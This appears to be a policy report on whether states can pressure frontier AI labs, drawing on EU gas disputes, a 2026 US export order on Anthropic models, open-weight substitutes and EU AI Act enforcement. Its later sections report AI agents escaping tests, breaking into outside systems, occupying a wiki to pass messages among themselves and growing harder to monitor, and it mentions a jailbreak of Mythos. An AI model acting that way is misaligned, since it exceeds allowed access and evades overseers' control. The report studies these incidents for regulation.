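| Foreign companies covered | EU turnover above €450 million | EU turnover above €1.5 billion |
| Maximum fine | at least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Climate transition plan | required | no longer required |
| EU-wide right to sue | yes | no |
| Compliance begins | July 2027 for the largest companies | July 2029 |

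Qatar deserves only part of the credit for this. European companies had attacked the law from the start, and the Commission's president announced a plan to simplify it in November 2024, a month before al-Kaabi's threat. The EU also promised the US government in August 2025 that the law would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. Qatar did not get everything it wanted. It supplied 12.1 per cent of the EU's LNG imports in 2024, according to S&P Global's *Qatar threatens to cut off EU LNG supply amid sustainability policy concerns* (2025). Those sales were worth several billion euros, so QatarEnergy probably still exceeds the higher threshold. It could face a fine of almost $1.5 billion on the same revenue.

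It is also unclear whether Qatar would have carried out its threat. It could sell to Asia, but it had long-term contracts with European companies and was expanding its export capacity, so it would soon need more customers. Europe could probably have replaced Qatar's gas, which made up an eighth of its LNG in 2025, but at a higher price. Neither side clearly had better alternatives. The EU weakened the law before any company had to comply, so it never found out whether Qatar was bluffing.

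### Why Gazprom changed and the LNG exporters did not

| | Gazprom's contracts | South Stream | Methane rules | Due diligence law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could check | customers who held the contracts | anyone who knew who owned the pipeline | auditors at foreign wells | auditors along whole supply chains |
| Gas market at the time of decision | well supplied | well supplied | severe shortage | tight but easing |
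| Supplier's government | restricted cooperation, then let Gazprom settle | signed treaties, went to the WTO | organised other exporters | threatened to stop deliveries |
| Better outside option | EU | EU | exporters | unclear |

Shortage explains much of the EU's retreat on methane, and the EU cited energy prices and security of supply. But shortage can't be the whole explanation, because American lobbying began before the war with Iran. *The Methane Regulation has been postponed*, from the Brussels think tank CEPS, concludes that the Commission "bowed to pressure" from industry and producer countries. The member governments also gave final approval to the weaker due diligence law on 24 February 2026, four days before the war started.

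Verification also mattered. A Polish or Bulgarian gas company could read its own contract and complain if Gazprom tried to restrict resale. Checking for leaks at thousands of American wells would take many independent auditors, and the Commission must now review whether there are enough. Exporters could therefore ask for more time without opposing the law's aim. But verification would have been just as hard in a year of cheap gas, when the EU might have accepted some imperfect reporting to get the rules started.

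The four cases also differ in who benefited. European gas companies and their customers stood to gain from a freer market in Gazprom's gas, so the Commission had powerful allies at home. Lower methane emissions benefit the whole world, and better working conditions benefit people in other countries, but European companies would have borne part of the cost, and many joined the foreign suppliers in opposing the rules. A safety condition on a lab is more like the methane rules in this respect, because local businesses would worry about losing a model that their competitors abroad could still use.

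The Commission could decide the Gazprom case itself, under existing competition law, which probably helped. The methane regulation went back to the European Parliament and 27 governments with a winter of high energy bills ahead. Its starting date was set in 2024, when nobody could know it would fall during a supply crisis.

Support from a home government did not always protect suppliers. The Russian government's decree, treaties and trade complaint did not save South Stream or Gazprom's resale bans. The US government had more leverage, because Europe depends on it for defence and had just accepted its tariffs. It also brought competing exporters together, so the EU could not play one against another. American labs could get similar help if several faced the same safety condition.

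### Can an AI service sail elsewhere?

A sceptic could say that Gazprom gave way only because the pipelines from western Siberia led to Europe, so it could not sell that gas elsewhere. An LNG seller can send a tanker to Japan instead if Europe's rules become too troublesome. On this view, a government dealing with a more mobile supplier can learn little from the EU's success with Gazprom.

The objection is partly right, but LNG exporters' ability to sell elsewhere depends on the market, whereas Gazprom's pipelines tied it to Europe regardless of market conditions. In the summer of 2020, buyers cancelled well over a hundred American LNG cargoes because gas prices everywhere were too low to make shipping them worthwhile. An exporter facing the methane rules that year would have had far more reason to comply than it had in 2026.

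AI services are currently like LNG but even easier to redirect, because a lab that left Japan could use the same chips to serve American customers within minutes. Unlike a cargo of gas, however, the same model can be sold in every country at once. If chips stop being scarce, leaving Japan would not free up any capacity the lab could sell elsewhere, which would put it closer to Gazprom's position in 2018.

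AI is also easier to trace than gas. A government that buys a model under a lab's name knows which lab trained it, so it would not face Hutchison's problem of a product mixed from many producers. But a lab's internal use of its models could be at least as hard to check as a leak at a Texas gas well.

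## Could a state do without the leading American models?

A state that threatens to exclude a lab has to be able to manage with the models that remain. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That night the company switched both off for every customer worldwide. Governments and companies abroad had to manage without Fable for nineteen days, until it returned on 1 July, much as they would if their own state had banned it.

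### The order of 12 June

Mythos 5 is very good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic built Fable 5 on it, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from using those abilities. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the US government acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had got around the safeguards. Officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

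The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models to a foreigner. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that this included foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. It objected that the jailbreak was narrow and would probably also work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted.

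Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the department privately informs a company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Commerce had often used such letters to stop shipments of chips to particular Chinese companies, but had never applied one to all foreigners. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) add in *Sovereign by necessity?* that using American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export. The government published no criteria for its decision.

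The administration relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos without a licence. Five days later Fable became available again to customers abroad, with tighter guardrails. The administration also kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, apparently through informal pressure, but later relented.

Allies had no special protection. According to Winter-Levy, Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the order, and they lost access along with everyone else. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Complaining seems to have gained them little. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski were still urging small and middle powers to negotiate guarantees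 of access, which suggests that few or none had them.

The US government, by contrast, did get Anthropic to change its conduct. Anthropic had declined to pause the release, but less than three weeks after losing all its Fable customers, it was selling the model with stronger safeguards. A middle power threatening exclusion would want this kind of result. But the order in effect closed Anthropic's whole market for the model, while a fairly large middle power accounts for perhaps 3 per cent of the company's revenue. The improvement may also have been small, if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak.

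### What customers had left

The shutdown was a mild test of whether the world could do without American AI, because Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, as did OpenAI's and Google's. Even so, Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had built the affected models into their daily work and had to stop mid-task. If a company has written its software around a single lab's models, switching to a rival model can take days or weeks, even if the rival is nearly as good.

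Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI: suppliers may raise their prices, ration what they sell or cut the country off. Competition between American labs protects against price rises, as long as customers can switch easily. It helps much less with rationing if every lab is short of chips, and not at all if the US government orders all of them to stop supplying the country. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* predicts some rationing anyway, because labs want to stop rivals from copying their models, prevent misuse and serve American buyers first when computing power is short.

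A government can threaten one American lab and rely on the others' models, but it needs a non-American alternative to threaten all of them or to withstand retaliation from the US government.

| Alternative | Capability | Cost | Delay | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another American lab | about equal | ordinary fees | days or weeks | the lab or the US government |
| A Chinese service over the internet | months behind | usually low fees | days or weeks | the developer or the Chinese government |
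| An open-weight model on domestic chips | months behind, and ageing | $1 billion or more in chips for a fairly large country | a year or more if the chips are not yet there | nobody, for a copy already downloaded |
| A national model | usually behind | hundreds of millions of dollars and up | years, if starting from nothing | the US government, by blocking new chips |
| An allied frontier model | level with the leaders, if it works | about $500 billion | four years | the US government, by blocking chips and coding tools |

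### Kimi K3 and the Chinese alternative

On 16 July, two weeks after Fable returned, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The next day President Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Xi also offered to work with African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries on AI through a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

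A country that used Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own servers would depend on China instead of the United States, and Beijing too can stop its companies from serving foreigners. But Moonshot later published the model's weights under a custom licence that lets others run it on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. China has no practical way to switch off copies that people have already downloaded, though it can stop its companies from publishing the next model.

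Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights came out. In one set of tests, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. In another, it started with a foothold in a simulated company network and had to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

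| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that could run any code on the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model at hacking, by 32 per cent to 24 on the overall V8 score and by 17 steps to 11 on the simulated network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tests. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most they could do, so an ordinary customer of those models would get less help than the table suggests. The simulated network also had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

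These results show a wide gap in the field where Mythos is strongest. The substitute looks better for a ministry that wants help with software or paperwork, which requires other abilities. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and the newer GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and other agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They contrast this with January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek caused excitement but hardly anyone used its R1 model for valuable work.

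### How many months behind?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model and compares when open and closed models reach the same level. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored the previous November. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by four months on average over the first five months of 2026. The latest estimate, from October, is six to seven months but covers only hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

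| Published | What the tests covered | Lag of the best open-weight models | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | general ability | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | general ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Summer 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| September 2026 | checking furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

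The later estimates in the table are higher, but they cover narrower skills, so the increase is poor evidence that open models are falling further behind. The two estimates for hacking roughly agree.

All of these estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers can't train for, as on public ones. A four-month gap on public tests would then be closer to eight months. But the private tests could overstate the gap, because people often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poor set-up can make a model look worse than it is.

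How much a six-month lag matters depends on the use, as Leicht argued in an interview with the podcast host Tom Reed a week after the June order. If an American company discovers a new material a few months before a European one, but both need two years to build a factory, the head start hardly matters. If AI also speeds up construction and testing, each product arrives a few months earlier and helps to improve the next, so the advantage compounds. In security, a country using a six-month-old model may face attackers using the latest one. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, and a country can fix those without Mythos.

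### A data centre and people to run it

Kimi K3's weights fit on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model takes far more equipment. At one byte per parameter, each running copy needs 2.8 terabytes of chip memory, the capacity of 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. That copy could serve a small office, or perhaps a few hundred people with modest needs.

Serving a whole country takes many thousands of chips. Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in December 2025. A country that provided 3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue would have accounted for up to 40,000 of them, if use was proportional to revenue. At around $30,000 a chip, replacing them would cost $1.2 billion, plus buildings and power. The true number could easily be several times lower, because much of Anthropic's computing power went into training new models, which a country running a finished model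 would not have to do. It could also be several times higher, because demand has grown enormously since. A government that spends billions on gas storage could probably still afford it.

A data centre on national soil offers little protection if its operator has to obey American orders. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* gives the example of Canada, which committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure while American cloud companies still ran key facilities. The EU is putting €20 billion into "AI Factories", a small fraction of the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Chatham House expects Europe to keep depending on American cloud companies. A state that wanted a real fallback would have to own the machines, or at least employ the people who run them. It would also need to have the chips delivered before any dispute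 began, because the US government can refuse a licence for new chips much more easily than it can disable chips the state already has.

Building a national model costs more than downloading an existing one, and the result is often no better. South Korea has HyperCLOVA X, trained on Korean language and culture, and the French defence ministry has hired Mistral AI to build a system that keeps military intelligence on French servers. Leicht worries that governments will protect such companies by pushing hospitals and businesses towards weaker products. In his example, French civil servants spend the first five minutes of each meeting trying to log into a French video service, then give up and telephone. He thinks Mistral would be more useful as a shared fallback if European allies lost access to American models.

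A company like Mistral has people who know how to train a model, which a state does not get by downloading one. If China stopped publishing weights, they could keep improving the last open model, for example by retraining it on new data. They would probably not keep pace with the frontier, but the fallback would become outdated more slowly.

### The $500 billion option

Leicht thinks the only certain protection is to build a frontier model. He told Reed that a group of allies (Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea) could do it for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.4 per cent of their combined output. He estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion, which puts the cost as of December 2026 at around $600 billion. For comparison, Anthropic alone has commitments of about $895 billion for computing and other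 purchases and leases.

Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen. Finance ministries would have to fund a speculative venture with no obvious customers. The project would also need around 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, about four times the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, measured by peak speed. And its engineers would need American coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. Without them, researchers in Europe would fall further behind from the first day, at least until they had built their own.

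The US government could withhold both the chips and the coding agents. Having just denied foreigners access to Fable because it considered the model too dangerous for them, it would have little reason to help them build an equivalent that it couldn't control. It could also retaliate by imposing tariffs or withholding intelligence from Europe during the war in Ukraine.

Lithuania's gas terminal suggests that the allies might benefit long before they had a finished model. Gazprom cut its price while the import ship was still being built. But Gazprom couldn't stop the South Korean yard that was building it. Unless the allies had already secured the chips, a plan for an allied model would be much less convincing, because the US government could stop it at several points.

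Europe has already built one expensive alternative to an American system, the Galileo satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately blurred the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite as the reason even close allies paid for Galileo. In 2004 the EU agreed to alter Galileo's planned signal so that the US military could jam it without jamming its own, and limited service began only in 2016. The example is encouraging in that Europe did end up with an independent system. But a navigation system is still useful ten years after it is built, whereas an allied model finished in 2030 that matched the 2026 frontier would be four years behind.

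### What the frontier premium does to the outside option

Whether any of these substitutes is good enough depends mainly on the frontier premium, the gap between the best models and cheaper ones. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace combine this gap with the speed of progress to describe four possible worlds. They call the one with fast progress and a large gap "Chokepoint World". The table matches their other three names to the combinations they seem to fit best, and its last column applies the earlier bargaining model.

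| World | Progress | Frontier premium | A state's outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | fast | large | poor, and worse each month |
| Tiered Access | slow | large | poor, but with time to catch up |
| Transform or Die | fast | small | good while newer open models keep coming |
| Adopt for Advantage | slow | small | good, and a stored model lasts for years |

In Chokepoint World, a few companies learn to prevent distillation, in which rivals train cheaper models on their output, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Models gain military and hacking abilities well beyond those of Mythos, so American security agencies have strong reasons to restrict them. A middle power would struggle to get access to such a model, so it could hardly threaten to ban it. The Carnegie researchers see the June order as the beginning of this world, and they advise countries to find a place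 in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

If the premium were small, by contrast, a government could exclude all three leading American labs without doing its economy much harm. The threat would be credible, but it would worry the labs less. Many customers elsewhere would also be switching to cheap alternatives, so the labs would be earning less from everyone and would have less profit to protect. They might also have less money for safety work. In such a market, the labs would readily lower their prices but might not change their conduct.

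Progress is fast, and open models are only some months behind. But a constant lag in months can mean a growing gap in ability, because models now improve more in six months than they did in the same period two years ago. If the lag stays at half a year while progress accelerates, the frontier premium rises and each middle power's outside option gets worse, even though its substitutes are improving quickly.

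### Weights keep, computing time doesn't

A downloaded model, like an oil reserve, lets a country hold out after losing a supplier. It is better than oil in one way because use does not deplete it. One download can serve any number of hospitals if there are enough chips, and the country never has to buy more from the seller it quarrelled with.

Computing time can't be stored. A chip that sits idle tonight doesn't provide an extra hour tomorrow, which is why Leicht says that countries can't stockpile AI capability. Electricity is a closer comparison than oil, since grid operators prepare for shortages by keeping spare power stations. A state could keep spare chips in the same way, but this is costly because chips lose value fast, while stored oil may even gain value. Companies typically write chips off over five or six years, so $1.2 billion of idle chips would lose at least $200 million a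 year.

A government could avoid most of that waste by using the chips for work that can wait, such as scientific simulations, and switching them to hospitals and the power grid in an emergency. Some factories similarly agree with their electricity suppliers to accept occasional cuts in return for lower bills. The government's plan would work only if it had already copied the model, adapted the hospitals' software and rehearsed the switch.

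Downloaded models also go out of date. If a country downloads a model that is six months behind the leading ones and gets no updates for a year, the model will then be about eighteen months behind. The country's hospital software may run as well as ever, but the country will be less protected against hackers, who will have newer tools.

Just Security's article on AI coercion proposes agreements like those behind the International Energy Agency, under which like-minded states would guarantee one another access. Promising computing time would be more useful than promising models, which any member can download anyway. The promise would be hardest to keep in a general cut-off, because every member would want its own chips at once and, unlike oil-importing states, would have no stockpile to sell from.

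*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures for European buyers, one of which resembles the energy market more closely. In "Brent Crude AI", models are interchangeable, as crude from different sellers is to a refinery, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. Buyers could switch between models as easily as Europe switches between LNG cargoes, and a chip shortage would raise prices for every buyer.

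### A fallback with weaker safeguards

A government could ask OpenAI to allow outside testing and plan to use Kimi K3 if OpenAI refuses. Having a substitute makes the government's threat to leave more credible, but switching to it would bring back some of the danger that the testing was supposed to reduce.

We can put rough numbers on this using the earlier example of a state deciding whether to carry out a ban. The government valued enforcement at $1 billion and expected to lose $600 million by going without the models. When it also feared $500 million in retaliation, the costs came to $1.1 billion and it backed down. Suppose a good open-weight model cuts the $600 million loss to $200 million. The costs fall to $700 million, and the government enforces the ban. But if the open model's weaker safeguards bring back $400 million worth of danger, they cancel the $400 million saving. The gain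 from enforcement falls to $600 million, and the government backs down again.

Switching to Kimi K3 may bring back less danger than that. Criminals can download it whether or not a government bans Anthropic, so a ban would give them little they don't already have. The added risk would come mostly from how the country's own hospitals, companies and ministries use the model. If the state hosts it, the state can log requests, block dangerous ones and limit what the model may do without a person's approval. These controls need skilled staff, and a careless ministry might leave them out, but the government would not be relying on Moonshot's safeguards.

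The problem also varies with the safety condition. An open-weight model is easier for outsiders to test than a closed one, because testers with the weights don't need the developer's permission. But a government would look foolish demanding that Anthropic guard its weights against spies while running its hospitals on weights that anyone can copy. It could fairly answer that Mythos is more dangerous, as the V8 results suggest. Incident reporting would also be harder, because a developer can't see what happens to downloaded copies, so the state would have to collect the reports itself.

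The wider effects may be worse than the domestic ones. If many governments adopt Chinese open-weight models as insurance, the developers have one more reason to keep publishing them. UK AISI considers the open release of a dangerous model a "persistent and irreversible" risk, because nobody can recall the copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models does not appear to cover open ones so far.

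Defenders of open models can point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a test with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences that stop one attack can then stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article as Delangue replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. The incident also weakens the assumption that a closed American model is always the safer choice, because the failure happened inside the lab, where a customer's government could see very little.

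UK AISI treats the months by which open models trail closed ones as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. A longer gap gives defenders more time and makes conditions on the frontier labs more valuable, but it also leaves a middle power with a worse substitute if it bans those labs. A government could ease this trade-off by holding the open models it would use instead to the standards it asks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its own testers would examine each model before a ministry could use it, which would cost money and leave the substitute a few more months behind.

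## Has the EU's law changed what frontier labs do?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already makes safety practices a condition of selling an AI model in the EU. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it covers Moonshot as well as OpenAI (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026). Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues compared, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

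The law's duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Labs have since had to answer detailed questions, and OpenAI has filed at least one incident report that American transparency laws probably didn't require. There is much less evidence that the law has made any lab do something expensive.

### Which models the law covers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks". These include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

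The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). A company like Mistral can therefore be too small to count as a frontier developer in California and still have the heavier duties in Europe. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that its model is not dangerous (WilmerHale, 2025). The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and its guidance on AI agents lists autonomy and tool use as factors that can decide whether it does. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Dipshan, *‘General Purpose’ AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act*), but the labs have since replaced most of their leading models.

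### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act describes labs' obligations only briefly. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A lab that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI writes a framework describing the levels of risk at which it would act. Before releasing a model, it tests for the dangers the code lists, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. If the risk is unacceptable, the lab must reduce it or hold the model back. Outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or the lab can't find anyone qualified. The lab must also protect its model weights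 against outside thieves and its own staff. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Each lab sets its own risk levels and judges whether a model has reached them. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

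Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the Code, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). SpaceXAI's predecessor, xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, so it has to show compliance in some other way. Christoph expects companies that did not sign to face more questions.

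### From a conversation to a ban

The Commission can put pressure on a lab in several ways, from an informal talk to removing its model from the market.

| Step | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Technical dialogue | discuss the lab's practices informally |
| Information request | ask for documents and written answers |
| Evaluation | test the model itself or appoint experts to do so |
| Required measures | tell the lab to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
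| Fine | take up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

The European Commission describes the dialogues as its first choice and the formal powers as a fallback, but it doesn't have to follow that order strictly. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask, during an evaluation, for the same access as the lab's own employees, including the weights, and have the lab switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. In an urgent case, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears at first sight to be a breach.

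That second power could make a threat more credible, because labs that release new models every few months can easily outwait a government that has to finish a two-year investigation before it can act.

The Commission can also settle by making a lab's promises legally binding, much as it did with Gazprom in 2018. Christoph notes that this resembles EU competition law. Such a settlement is probably the most likely way for the Act to change what labs do.

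The regulator that handled the Gazprom case had decades of experience with such cases, but the AI Office is new and small. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The office can call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, but Tech Policy Press notes that few people anywhere are qualified to evaluate frontier models and that those who are have no agreed method. Christoph reports that the Brussels group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

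### Agents that got out

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions. One topic was whether labs run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

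The question had become urgent that summer. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic model got into three outside organisations' systems, also during testing. OpenAI agents had earlier occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

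OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents. The office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. According to Uuk, the office asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the labs had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

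The European Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December, the Commission's public position was still that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it had not accused either of breaking the law.

### Does the law reach a model in testing?

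All these incidents raise the same legal problem, which is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (text reproduced by SpringLex, 2024). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, concludes that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to treat an escaped agent as a product that someone has put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

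The Commission has given two answers on when the rules apply. An anonymous official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce them during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This narrower answer makes liability depend partly on where the damage occurs. The Commission gave Soares a broader answer, saying that the duties to assess and reduce risk last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. On that view, a careless test could break the law even if the model never escaped.

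The broader reading is strongest for a model that the lab later sells, because a developer can hardly assess a finished product's risks without looking at how it behaved in testing. It is weaker for a model that never leaves the lab. This matters for the Hugging Face case because OpenAI found that a research model for internal use had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Act's preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Hugging Face's European customers might well argue that their rights were affected.

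*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examined four ways to bring internal models under the Act, and the objections to them, before any of these incidents. Pistillo found the exception for scientific research especially complicated. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is built like a product safety law, around the moment when something goes on sale. It is therefore poorly suited to a model that does harm before then.

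If the courts prefer the narrow reading, the strongest law any middle power has could not be used to limit internal use. The uncertainty already weakens the Commission's threat, since a lab that expects to win in court has less reason to change. But a long public case about rogue agents would be unpleasant even for a company that won it, and Gazprom settled even though its legal position was stronger than it might have looked from outside.

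### What have the labs changed?

Frontier labs were publishing written safety policies before the Code existed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies. The EU made an existing practice mandatory, which makes it harder to abandon but changes little about what labs do.

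Two later revisions look more like responses to the EU's law. xAI had published a draft policy in February 2025 and missed its own deadline for finishing it. It released a full version that August, about three weeks after signing the Code's safety chapter. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. The Code names that risk, but California's law does not. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list in April, before the Code came out, so the labs were not all moving toward tracking such risks anyway. But Google DeepMind attributed its change to its own research, and both revisions are mainly changes to written policy.

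California's SB 53 makes the EU's effect harder to isolate because it covers much of what the EU's law covers, as the table shows for the six practices described at the beginning. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

| Practice | EU Code | California's SB 53 | Could a lab confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk policy | framework for the AI Office, public summary if needed | full framework in public | yes |
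| Incident reports | within 2 to 15 days | within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | yes |
| Outside testing | required, with exceptions | lab discloses whether it used any | partly, by releasing elsewhere first |
| Security of weights | protection against thieves and insiders | lab describes its own practices | no |
| Limits on internal use | disputed | regular summaries of risk assessments for the state | no |
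| Delayed release | if the lab judges the risk unacceptable | none | yes |

The EU asks for clearly more than California does on outside testing and the security of model weights. Those would be the best places to look for the EU's influence, but the big labs were already inviting some outside testers before 2025, and they reveal little about their security. California goes further on labs' internal use of their models, which its law plainly covers, but its penalties are far smaller than the EU's, at no more than $1 million per violation.

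The Californian law also shows that requiring labs to follow their own policies may achieve little. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The EU's Code has the same weakness, because it also lets labs write their own rules, and they can word them loosely.

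The two laws differ most clearly on incident reporting. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that American transparency laws would not cover the German wiki incident. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office. It had also reported the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But it did not report an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service programmers use to download code. Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged the Act had required a report.

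Even the wiki report is weaker evidence of the law's effect than it looks. The Commission would not say when it received the report, and OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that the Code's deadlines also don't clearly apply, because a wiki full of agents is neither a typical security breach nor serious harm. OpenAI promised to publish its own standard for disclosing such events.

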